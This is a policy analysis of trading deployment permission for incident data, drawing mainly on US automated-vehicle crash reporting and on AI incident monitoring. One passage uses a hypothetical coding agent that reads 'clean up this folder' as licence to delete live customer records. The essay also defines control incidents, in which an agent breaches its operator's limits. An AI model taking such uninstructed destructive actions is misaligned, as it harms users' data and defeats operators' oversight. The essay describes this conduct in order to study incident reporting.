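# Trading deployment permission for incident data in frontier AI oversight

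## What is exchanged, and the kinds of data involved

A regulator sometimes lets a firm put a new product into use on easier terms than the ordinary rules allow, on condition that the firm reports what goes wrong and how much people use the product. Versions of this exchange exist for driverless vehicles, aviation, medical products and finance, and researchers and legislators have proposed others for companies that build artificial intelligence (AI).

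Regulators would make this trade because they usually know less about a new system than the firm that built it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, found "systemic opacity" in the AI industry, with gaps in information about safety practices, testing before release and effects after it. Even basic facts can be missing. When the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published its first crash data on automated vehicles in 2022, it warned that nobody could use the figures to compare manufacturers' safety, because only the manufacturers knew how many vehicles they had on the road and how far those vehicles had driven.

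Neither the regulator nor the firm knows everything about a model before release. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, point out that language models can show unexpected capabilities after release, and that audits beforehand may not prevent every incident. A government can order a firm to hand over what it already knows, but what nobody knows yet emerges only when the product is used. This gives a regulator a reason to allow early release, with conditions.

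### What each side can bring

The most a regulator can offer is a permit, without which the firm could not operate. A waiver or exemption is narrower and lets the firm operate without meeting a particular rule, usually for a limited time or number of units. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority offered this kind of relief in 2016 when it opened the first regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which firms try products under relaxed rules. According to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), more than 70 jurisdictions had sandboxes by the early 2020s.

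A regulator can also leave the rules unchanged but reduce the consequences for a firm that breaks them or causes harm, for example by promising lighter penalties to firms that report their own mistakes. A legislature can create a safe harbour, which protects a firm from a penalty or lawsuit if the firm meets stated conditions. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection, or regulatory "good faith" credits, for firms that disclose close calls with AI. The US Congress can also offer preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that would override state AI laws and give the federal government power to block a model.

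In return for permission to deploy, regulators usually require at least a report of each harm event, meaning an event that caused injury, damage or loss. They can also ask for reports of near misses, in which harm could have happened but did not; usage data, which shows how much people use a system, who they are and what they use it for; and logs, which record step by step what a system did.

Logs matter especially for AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating software tools with little supervision. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, system details and information about tools as the key items for an investigation, and public incident databases lack all of them. If a report records only that an agent deleted a customer's files, the reader cannot tell whether the user gave a careless instruction, a tool malfunctioned or the agent went beyond what the user asked.

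The offer and the request can conflict. Wei and Heim observe that reporting systems rarely both teach safety lessons and hold firms accountable, because firms that fear fines will not volunteer reports. A regulator that promises leniency gets more reports but gives up some of its power to punish what they reveal.

### Exchanges and reporting duties

A reporting duty is a legal obligation to report that comes with no relief in return. For example, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires the companies it names to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles in the US. The EU and California also impose incident reporting duties on some AI developers, and New York will from 2027. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, call the existing obligations narrow and fragmented.

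Evidence about reporting duties does not automatically apply to exchanges. Wei and Heim cite a finding that laws requiring firms to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly by deterring careless practices. Such laws apply whether or not a firm wants anything from the state, whereas an exchange reaches only firms that want the relief enough to accept its terms, so its data may describe an unusual group. Unlike a plain duty, an exchange lets the regulator withdraw the permission as a sanction, but the regulator may be reluctant to do so. Wei and Heim note that agencies sometimes avoid soliciting reports that could reflect badly on them, and such reports could embarrass an agency more if it had approved the product early.

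The regulator also needs a permission to grant or a burden to lift, and for AI models in the United States it may have little of either. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The same section rules out reading it as authority for a mandatory licence or permit. The legal forum Just Security argued that the president could not have imposed a permit without an existing statute or a new law. Because developers already have permission to deploy, a regulator in that position would have to offer something else, such as protection from lawsuits or from state law.

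The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), argues that practice has moved away from this formal position. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. On July 8, the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

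If the think tank is right, the government has a permission it could trade for data. The James Madison Institute, another think tank, warns that an administration able to block a laboratory's revenue can extract concessions, which may begin in the public interest and end as restrictions on speech. Outsiders also cannot read the arrangement's terms, which makes it hard to call it an exchange. The administration finalised the framework in August, but CBS News, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), found it unpublished in September, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found the same on October 13. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether it covers incidents after release. The White House also planned to exempt "open" models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (2026).

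### From hazard to harm

There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. Wei and Heim use a working definition that covers both harm events and near misses. Both start with a hazard, which is a flaw or condition in the system, followed by a situation that exposes the hazard to the outside world.

Suppose an AI coding agent tends to treat the instruction "clean up this folder" as permission to delete anything it cannot identify. This tendency is a hazard, and it may go unnoticed in testing. When a company connects the agent to its live customer database, that creates a situation. If the agent then issues a command to delete customer records and an access control blocks it, the company has had a near miss. If the command goes through and there is no backup, the company has had a harm event. A regulator that collects only harm events would learn about the second case but not the first, even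 though the agent behaved identically in both.

Incidents that do no harm may be far more common than those that do. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harm events. These figures come from medicine, and nobody has established the ratio for AI. It would be hard to establish because, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, although such systems are standard in mature high-risk industries.

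The agent in the example is also misaligned. A system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer or operator did not intend. The word does not imply malice, and many AI incidents do not involve misalignment. When a fraudster gets a chatbot to write scam emails, for example, the chatbot has done what its user asked, and the problem is misuse. A misaligned system can also go a long time without hurting anyone. Counts of injuries are therefore a weak way to find misalignment. Near misses, logs and reports of control incidents are better. In a control incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits or oversight, whether or not harm follows.

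### Why a count of reports misleads

Suppose the regulator gets its reports. It still cannot read safety directly off the number of them. Mengesha and colleagues identify three things that any raw count mixes together: how readily people observe and report incidents, how widely the system is in use, and how often each use does harm. They define exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". Exposure data are the part of usage data that counts those opportunities, such as miles driven or agent runs. It helps to split observing from reporting, because a firm can fail at either one, and the result is an identity with four terms:

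reports = exposure × event rate × detection rate × share reported

The event rate is the number of events per unit of exposure. The detection rate is the share of events that the firm itself notices. The share reported is the fraction of noticed events that the firm passes on. Here are two imaginary operators of driverless cars:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (million miles) | 50 | 10 |
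| Crashes per million miles | 2 | 6 |
| Actual crashes | 100 | 60 |
| Detection rate | 95% | 40% |
| Share reported | 100% | 75% |
| Reports received | 95 | 18 |
| Reports per million miles | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Firm A files more than five times as many reports as Firm B, although its cars are three times as safe per mile. The last row is more worrying, because even a regulator that divides reports by mileage will conclude that the two firms are about equally safe, with Firm B slightly ahead. Exposure data remove only one of the three distortions.

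Both distortions are plausible. NHTSA cautions that a manufacturer with advanced data links to its vehicles may report more crashes than one without them, simply because it learns of more. Consumer Reports, in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, gave the example of Ford, which learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks late, from a social media post. Ford learned of another, in Philadelphia, a month afterwards, when federal investigators contacted it.

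The same arithmetic applies to trends. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations US users had with chatbots while seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of them the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. Between 2024 and 2025, the total rose from about 4 million to 12 million and the number of bad conversations from about 2.4 million to 4 million, so the failure rate fell from roughly 60% to 33% while the total harm grew. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, and the team's model gave only a 59% probability that harm per conversation was falling while use grew. But a regulator with only the count of bad conversations would have been wrong about whether the risk per conversation was rising or falling.

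To estimate the event rate from reports, a regulator also needs to know the exposure, the detection rate and the share reported. It can demand exposure data, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has urged NHTSA to do for miles travelled. It can raise the detection rate by making firms monitor their products, and Consumer Reports wants any manufacturer that can receive crash data to have a duty to look for crashes. The share reported is the hardest to determine because a firm with something to lose has a reason to withhold reports, so the regulator needs sources that the firm does not control. US aviation has such sources for collisions with wildlife. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of those collisions reach the regulator's reporting systems, and at least ten systems besides the central one supply reports.

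### The case for and the case against

Supporters of exchanges think that real use reveals things no test can. *Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that the main advantage of sandboxes is the information they generate. Regulators, established companies, start-ups, investors and consumers can learn about a technology together, and later rules can be based on evidence. Bommasani and colleagues call for "evidence-generating policy" on similar grounds. They add that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious failure, so someone has to monitor what happens after release. That last argument supports reporting in general, and a simple duty to report would meet that need. The case for an exchange also depends on the premise that, without the relief, the product would not be in use or the firm would not share what it sees.

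Opponents ask who carries the risk when the firm gets to release its product and the regulator gets its data. The people whom the product might injure may get nothing and may never have agreed to take part. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who called for "robust legal liability" and regulation, and described frontier AI developers as companies "whose costs are borne by the American people". Pascal was criticising industry self-regulation, but the objection applies to any scheme that lets a firm deploy first and report later. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) calls informed consent for real-world tests sensible but insufficient to settle who is liable, and a pedestrian who meets a driverless car has not given consent.

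The two sides of the exchange conflict over the number of users. The 2024 paper on sandboxes calls for enough customers to produce statistically relevant data, which for rare harms means a lot of people. If a product has caused no harm in *n* uses, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence only that the true rate of harm is below about 3/*n*. To show with that confidence that a system harms someone less than once in a million uses, a regulator must observe about three million uses without harm.

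Near misses could ease this considerably. If they really were 300 times as common as harm events, a system that harms someone once in a million uses would produce about three near misses in its first 10,000, and the regulator could step in long before the first injury. This works only if the near misses have the same causes as the harms, and if the firm notices and reports them. It also assumes that the first serious harm will be small enough to learn from, which is reasonable for a single car but much less so for an AI model that millions of people use at once.

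## The US crash reporting order for automated vehicles

Since 2021, Standing General Order 2021-01 has required companies that make or run automated cars in the United States to report certain crashes to NHTSA, the car safety regulator. Companies get no permit, exemption or protection in return, and NHTSA can fine them if they do not comply, so the order is a reporting duty rather than an exchange. It is still useful for judging exchanges because it has run for five years, long enough to show what firms notice, what they report and what a regulator does with the reports.

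NHTSA used to rely on news stories, police referrals and voluntary calls from companies to learn of crashes involving automated vehicles, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Manufacturers also filed early-warning reports under an older regulation, but only every quarter. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, those reports left out fatal crashes unless somebody had alleged a defect, and they did not identify which cars had automation.

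NHTSA issued the order on June 29, 2021, under a statute that lets it require reports from "any person", and has since amended it three times. The *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) took effect that August. The original order gave companies one day to report even crashes that led only to a tow-away or an inflated air bag, and by the end of the year NHTSA (2021) had decided to relax this requirement. The *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) followed on May 15, 2023. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) says the industry had originally sought some of its changes.

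*NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, recalls public speculation in early 2025 that the new administration would repeal the order. NHTSA kept the order but scaled it back. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), is dated April 24, 2025, and took effect that June 16.

### What companies must report

The order covers Level 2 driver assistance systems and automated driving systems. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed at the same time, but the human driver must pay full attention throughout. An automated driving system, which covers Levels 3 to 5 on the industry's scale, does all the driving. At Level 3 a human must be ready to take over on request, at Level 4 the system needs no human within a limited area or set of conditions, and at Level 5 it can drive anywhere. NHTSA treats a prototype automated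 driving system the same as a finished one, so a test car counts as automated even with a safety operator behind the wheel.

A crash falls under the order if the system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the end of the crash. Without the 30-second window, if a driver assistance system could not handle a bend and handed control back two seconds before the car hit a barrier, the manufacturer could call this a human driver's crash. NHTSA chose the window to allow for the time a handover takes and for drivers' confusion about whether they or the car are in control. Failed attempts to switch the system on also count. Because the rule considers only whether the system was active around the time of the crash, a reported crash may have had nothing to do with the automation.

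The order defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The automated car need not touch anything. If the car swerves and a van hits a cyclist while trying to avoid it, the company must treat this as a crash involving its car.

The deadline runs from the moment the company has "notice" of the crash. NHTSA defines notice as information from any source and in any form, including data sent by the car, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a newspaper article. The company must report an alleged crash even if it has not verified the facts.

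The company then has five calendar days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or an air bag inflated. For automated driving, it must also report within five days if a vehicle was towed away. Less serious crashes involving automated driving go into a monthly report, due on the 15th of the following month. Level 2 systems have no monthly report, so the order does not require companies to tell NHTSA about Level 2 crashes that meet none of the five-day criteria.

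A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a cap of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. NHTSA can also ask the Justice Department to sue.

The reporting duty applies only to companies that NHTSA has named and served, of which there were 106 in May 2026. They include car makers, suppliers of automation equipment and fleet operators. Private owners don't have to report, and neither does a new company until NHTSA adds it to the list.

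### What the 2025 amendment removed

| | Before June 16, 2025 | Since June 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital transport or vulnerable road user | One day, with an update within ten days | Five days |
| Air bag inflation | Five days | Five days |
| Tow-away | Five days, for both kinds of system | Five days, for automated driving only |
| Other crashes with automated driving | All, monthly | Monthly, if damage exceeds $1,000, or the car hit something, or no other vehicle was involved |
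| Same crash known to several companies | Each reports | One reports, unless another has materially different information |
| Month without a crash | Company files a statement to that effect | Company files nothing |

NHTSA had good reasons for dropping the one-day report. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often began its own follow-up several days later. NHTSA found that most companies contacted it directly and immediately about especially serious crashes. It also found that duplicate reports added little and sometimes confused staff, who could not immediately tell that a second report concerned a crash they already knew about.

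The case for dropping some minor crashes is weaker. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains that the new limits exclude many incidents in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated car, and that reports of "fender benders" were less likely to help investigators. NHTSA also accepts in the notice that automation can contribute to a crash even when the car is stationary. If a robotaxi stops abruptly in traffic for no reason and the car behind bumps it, causing $800 of damage and no injury, the robotaxi's operator no longer has to report the crash. A series of such crashes might be the first sign that the robotaxi tends to stop without cause.

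A month without reports can mean that no crash occurred, that the company did not hear of one, or that it failed to file. Under the old rule, a company with no crashes to report had to say so each month, and an untruthful statement breached the order. NHTSA now has to find missing crashes through police reports, the press and consumer complaints, which it says it checks. With 106 companies, the old rule could have produced at most 1,272 monthly statements of no crashes a year.

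NHTSA estimates that the reporting burden fell from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208, or 39%. Abolishing whole categories of paperwork accounts for 5,639 hours of the reduction. The rest comes from less duplication, companies' greater experience and better estimates. NHTSA allows two hours per report, including an hour of an engineer's time and 20 minutes of a lawyer's. The total labour cost is about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $22,000 for each of the 110 companies that NHTSA expects the order to cover.

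Even that may be too high. The estimate assumes 9,129 initial reports a year, while NHTSA received reports of 1,304 crashes in the first six and a half months under the new rules, a pace of about 2,400 a year. The forecast allows for growing use of the technology over three years, but reports would have to rise nearly fourfold to reach it. In May 2026, NHTSA said its forecast for Level 2 was consistent with the reports it had been receiving. That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 figures unless reports rose sharply in early 2026.

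The amendment was also part of a broader effort to reduce regulation. NHTSA announced it on the same day as wider access to exemptions from vehicle standards. The agency's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said the two measures would let manufacturers "spend less time on unnecessary process", as quoted in FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). Companies gained wider access to exemptions even though the amendment reduced what they had to report under the order.

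### What the reports have led to

Of the 1,304 crashes that companies reported between June 16 and the end of 2025, 517 involved automated driving and 787 involved Level 2 systems. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), an analysis for NHTSA that goes further back, covers 1,493 separate crashes in which automated driving was in use within the 30 seconds before the crash. Yearly totals from before and after June 2025 are not comparable because the rules for which crashes companies must report changed.

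Crash totals differ widely between firms. By August 2025, Tesla had reported more than 2,300 crashes since the order began, and it accounted for 40 of the 43 fatal ones, according to The Verge Today's *Tesla autopilot fsd crash report delay nhtsa*. The totals are not adjusted for mileage, and Tesla's cars send crash data to the company, which many competitors' cars do not, so the figures cannot establish that Tesla's system is the most dangerous.

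NHTSA uses the reports mainly to choose which crashes to look into. It expects three-quarters of them to take an analyst 15 minutes and the rest about two hours. NHTSA says that between June 2025 and July 2026, its follow-up with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. Crashes that NHTSA learned of through the order or the press also contributed to an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage of investigation, into whether the system detects when poor visibility degrades its performance and warns the driver in time.

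Seven recalls in about a year suggest that the reports are useful, but do not show how many of the defects NHTSA would have found anyway. One of the investigations is documented well enough to follow from the first reports to the recall.

### From 16 crashes to a recall: Avride

Avride runs automated cars in Dallas and Austin with an operator in the driver's seat. Since December 3, 2025, it has offered rides to the public in Dallas through Uber. On May 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation because of crash reports Avride had filed under the order. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) counts 16 crashes in a fleet of about 200 vehicles. Nobody died and there was one alleged minor injury, so a regulator that collected only injury reports would have had a single case to examine.

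Investigators reviewed video of each crash and saw cars change lanes into the path of vehicles beside them, fail to slow for stopped or slow traffic, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. Each car had an operator inside who did not prevent the crash. NHTSA suspected "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

On June 26, NHTSA asked Avride for details of these crashes and any similar incidents. Avride replied on August 7. On August 13 its safety board decided that the car's behaviour warranted a formal notice to NHTSA, and on August 19 the company filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), which covers 223 systems. The defective software could steer a car into an adjacent lane without yielding to a vehicle there, with so little warning that the operator might not have time to react. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement*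 (2026) acknowledged the recall a week later.

The investigation record lists 18 reports, but three are versions of the same report, so they cover 16 crashes. Avride's recall report lists 21 incidents, and neither record accounts for the other five.

Avride repaired the software in three updates, released between January 5 and March 26, and finished installing the last on April 27, nine days before NHTSA opened the investigation. The repair therefore cannot clearly be credited to the order, although having to report each crash may have encouraged it. The investigation did produce a formal defect finding and a public account of what had gone wrong, neither of which Avride had filed when it installed the fix. In the summer, Avride also began installing another update, which warns the operator of a possible collision.

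The recall covers only sideways movements. NHTSA had also been concerned about cars that hit stationary objects or failed to slow for traffic, but the recall report does not describe a remedy for those problems.

To diagnose the defect, Avride examined the crashes together with its records of near misses and disengagements (when the automated system stops driving or the operator takes over). The order doesn't require companies to report near misses or disengagements, and NHTSA's standing data contained only the crashes. Avride had the other records all along, but it reviewed them together with the crashes only after NHTSA asked about a wider set of incidents.

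### What NHTSA does not receive

NHTSA invited comments on the order in March 2026 and received 14, four of them from one person. Most supported keeping the order, and several included requests to add near misses, mileage, independent checks or more detail about the crash scene. NHTSA made no changes. It rejected a request to drop Level 2 systems because those reports had informed numerous investigations, and it rejected an industry request to count the five days as business days.

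NHTSA responded briefly that reporting near misses, which involve no impact, would increase the burden. It would, and a rule that covered every instance of hard braking would overwhelm the agency with reports. But companies could report a narrower set, such as cases in which an operator had to take over to avoid a collision, or they could report monthly totals. The Avride review suggests that at least one operator already keeps the necessary records. NHTSA can request them in an investigation, but only after enough crashes have occurred to justify opening one.

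Consumer Reports (2026) objected that, under the order's definition of notice, a manufacturer must report the crashes it learns of but has no duty to look for them, and it called for such a duty. Ford, for example, learned of the two fatal crashes weeks late. Its cars sent the company data for evaluating its BlueCruise driver assistance system, but federal investigators found that Ford had not designed those data programmes to transmit crash information. Under the order's wording, Ford's five days to report the San Antonio crash would have started only when it saw the social media post.

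NHTSA replied that notice of a crash already covers information from any source, not just data from the car. That doesn't resolve Consumer Reports' complaint, because a company can still report fewer crashes by not looking for them.

This matters most for Level 2 driver-assistance systems. Most cars with these systems belong to private owners, and NHTSA warns that a manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. Even then, the owner may not mention that the system was on. Operators of automated fleets generally record far more data and receive it sooner. NHTSA's totals for automated driving are therefore probably more complete than its totals for driver assistance.

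NHTSA does not publish everything it receives. Companies can claim confidentiality for three items: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating within the conditions its system is designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. To keep part of a narrative confidential, a company brackets the words and sends NHTSA a justification. NHTSA then withholds those words until its chief counsel rules on the claim. Consumer Reports argues that details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, count as confidential.

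NHTSA gets the full text, but redaction prevents researchers from working out what the car did. Without the software version, they also cannot tell whether an update solved a problem. State governments are in the same position, because NHTSA is not allowed to give them the confidential text either. Yet NHTSA wants to replace what it calls an onerous patchwork of state rules with consistent federal requirements, which would make states more dependent on reports they cannot read in full.

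NHTSA also rejected calls for independent verification, because it wants to hear of crashes while the evidence is fresh and checking each report first would cause delay. That is a fair reason not to verify reports before companies file them, but a weaker one for not auditing a sample afterwards. Tesla's record shows why such an audit might be useful.

### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla after finding that the company had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. The rules at the time required Tesla to report most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them. Tesla submitted many of the late reports in a single batch and others one by one. It told NHTSA that the delays were caused by a data collection problem that it had since fixed. *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance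 systems* (Shepardson, 2025) reported that the audit aimed to establish the cause and extent of the delays and what Tesla had done about them.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), sent to Tesla on September 25, listed more than 120 potentially late reports. NHTSA also said it had information alleging that customers had told Tesla about crashes that Tesla might not have reported. In a revised letter of October 10, NHTSA described data sources that Tesla had designed to find reportable crashes but that had not been identifying them as intended. Tesla had begun reviewing the older data, and NHTSA asked whether it had finished. Faults in some cars' communication modules may also have delayed information.

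In the October letter, NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, citing a newspaper article. According to the headline, Tesla blamed a drunk driver, not its software. Whether a company must report a crash does not depend on who is to blame. The company has notice if someone alleges that the system was in use within the 30-second window and the other criteria apply.

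The audit's outcome may depend on when Tesla received notice of each crash. The order's definition of notice includes electronic information from any internal source, which suggests that Tesla had notice when crash data reached its servers, even if no employee looked at the data for months. NHTSA asked for the date Tesla first received notice of each crash and, for some reports, the date the first employee learned of it. If only the second date counted, a company could delay its duty to report by not looking at its data.

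The possible penalty is large, but it soon reaches a cap. At the maximum daily rate, a company hits it after about 5,000 days of violation, added across all violations in a related series. If NHTSA treated 120 late reports as separate violations in one such series, Tesla would reach the cap once each report was about six weeks late, and further delay would not increase the penalty.

NHTSA gave Tesla until November 21, 2025, to answer the revised letter. It does not appear to have published a finding, a penalty or a closing report since. It has previously penalised the robotaxi firm Cruise under the order. The Tesla audit confirms that many reports arrived months after the crashes, but it is still unsettled whether Tesla broke the order or whether anyone deliberately withheld reports. Reports delayed by a faulty data system would look much the same in NHTSA's database as reports delayed on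 purpose.

### Crashes without miles

The order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) wants NHTSA to collect mileage, and points out that the order is the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation. NHTSA replied that the order is an early-warning mechanism, not a way to compare companies, and that it can ask for mileage during an investigation.

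This is a reasonable position for finding defects. NHTSA could see from video, without a crash rate, that Avride's cars were moving into occupied lanes. However, it needs a crash rate to judge whether a fleet is getting safer.

According to an analysis published by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The crash reports required by the order are not enough to make this kind of comparison.

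An analyst making such a comparison needs a count of crashes, the miles driven and a crash rate for human drivers on similar roads. The order supplies only the count. Waymo supplied the mileage and chose the human comparison, so outsiders can question the method but cannot reproduce the result from NHTSA's data alone. NHTSA also cannot make the same comparison for a competitor that keeps its mileage private. Companies have more reason to publish good results than poor ones, so voluntary figures probably make the industry as a whole look safer than it is.

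A good average crash rate could not replace crash reports either. A fleet could be far safer than human drivers overall and still have a software fault that makes it dangerous in one situation, such as a lane change in dense traffic. If that situation were rare, the fault would hardly affect the average. A regulator needs mileage to tell whether the fleet is safe enough and individual reports to find the fault. Companies that already track both could supply the mileage with little extra work.

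### How long the order will last

NHTSA wrote in the third amendment that the reporting duty continues for three years after the date of issue, until April 24, 2028. *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, a note by the law firm Honigman, instead gives April 2026, which is three years after NHTSA signed the second amendment, but the third amendment replaced the second.

Under federal law, nobody has to answer an agency's request for information unless the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has approved it, and these approvals expire. OMB last approved the order's reporting requirement on March 6, 2023, for three years. In May 2026, NHTSA asked for another three. If an approval lapsed, a company might argue that it did not have to report, even though the order was still in force.

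NHTSA intends to replace the order with a permanent regulation. It planned to publish a proposal in November 2025, according to Honigman, but was still drafting one on July 31, 2026. NHTSA has told critics of the order's scope that they may be able to raise their objections once a proposal appears, so the disputes over near misses, mileage and the duty to look for crashes are likely to return then. If no permanent rule is in force by April 2028, the duty to report will end unless NHTSA renews the order again.

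## Vehicle exemptions and driving permits that carry data duties

In two other American schemes, companies must supply data in return for permission that the regulator can withdraw. The federal government exempts some unusual vehicles from its safety standards, and California issues permits to run automated cars on its roads.

### How a federal exemption works

US car makers certify for themselves that a new model meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, without asking the government to approve it. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and air bags, but no federal standard yet covers how well software drives. A company therefore needs no federal permission to use its driving software in a conventional car with a steering wheel and pedals. A car built without those controls will probably fail several standards, so its maker needs an exemption.

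NHTSA grants two kinds. A special exemption covers research, demonstrations and a few similar purposes, and NHTSA issues it by letter. A general exemption allows commercial use and takes longer. The manufacturer must establish one of four grounds:

- meeting the standard would cause it substantial economic hardship;
- the exemption would help it develop or test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard requires;
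- the exemption would help it develop or test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering safety;
- the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard.

NHTSA then publishes the application, invites public comment and decides whether an exemption would serve the public interest. On every ground except hardship, the law caps the exemption at 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months.

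The cap limits the damage if NHTSA has misjudged a vehicle, but it also limits how much can be learned about the vehicle's safety. Suppose 2,500 robotaxis each drive 50,000 miles in a year, or 125 million miles in total. The US traffic death rate is roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a year without a death would show only that the fleet's death rate was probably below 2.4 per 100 million miles, twice the national figure. NHTSA would need data on less serious events to judge the fleet sooner.

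### Zoox's exemption

Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, makes a robotaxi with no steering wheel. NHTSA first granted Zoox an exemption for demonstrations, which covered only vehicles on an agreed list and barred the company from charging for rides. Zoox then applied for a general exemption. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) invited comments on the application and on the conditions it should attach.

NHTSA (2026) granted Zoox an exemption from parts of eight standards, effective from July 31, 2026, to July 31, 2028. Zoox can deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026), which called the approval a first for the robotaxi industry. Zoox had 105 vehicles at the time. It still needs state and local approval before it can charge passengers.

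In return, Zoox must send NHTSA additional reports, including on crashes and inappropriate stops. It must also publish maps of where its vehicles operate and keep its remote operators in the United States. The duty to report stops fills a gap left by the 2025 changes to the crash order, because Zoox has to report an inappropriate stop even if nobody runs into the vehicle.

The eight standards cover things like windscreen wipers, lamps and the protection of passengers in a crash, and none concerns driving behaviour. NHTSA used the exemption from them to get information about driving software. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that Zoox's equipment exceeded the performance the standards require, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the driving system would "operate appropriately".

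NHTSA can also change the terms of an exemption as it learns more. In the past, it rarely attached conditions to general exemptions, and those conditions stayed the same for the life of the vehicle. Now it issues an "operational authorization" with the exemption, which sets out what the vehicles may do at first. A company that wants to expand asks for a new authorization, and NHTSA can demand more evidence before agreeing. It can also tighten the terms or, as Morrison pointed out, withdraw the exemption.

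This makes the exchange a repeated one, which suits a product whose software changes every few weeks. However, the public has less say in it. NHTSA must invite comments before it grants an exemption, but it designed the authorizations so it could change them quickly, apparently without another round of comment.

### The 2025 framework

On April 24, 2025, the Transportation Department announced its automated vehicle framework, which opened special exemptions to American-built vehicles. NHTSA had previously granted them only to imported vehicles, which put companies that built their cars in the United States at a disadvantage. Between 2016 and 2025, it exempted more than 460 imported automated vehicles for over 360 projects, so most projects can have involved only one or two vehicles. In June 2025, NHTSA announced a faster process for general exemptions, including the adjustable authorizations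 it later used for Zoox.

The framework also eased the crash order, but companies that wanted an exemption could face new conditions of their own. NHTSA can use those conditions to collect data that the eased order no longer requires, as it did with Zoox's stops.

NHTSA cannot use an exemption to require extra data from Waymo, the country's leading operator of paid robotaxi rides, because Waymo installs its system in conventional cars. Whether a company owes NHTSA the extra data therefore depends on the design of its vehicles. If two fleets ran equally risky software, only the fleet without steering wheels would have to report its inappropriate stops.

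### AV STEP, the exchange that NHTSA abandoned

NHTSA had earlier proposed AV STEP, a voluntary exchange that could have reached more companies. It published the proposal, *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), on January 15, 2025, five days before President Trump took office. According to Covington's *NHTSA Proposes New Autonomous Vehicle Program* (2025), vehicle manufacturers, software developers, fleet operators and the firms that combine the parts could all have applied.

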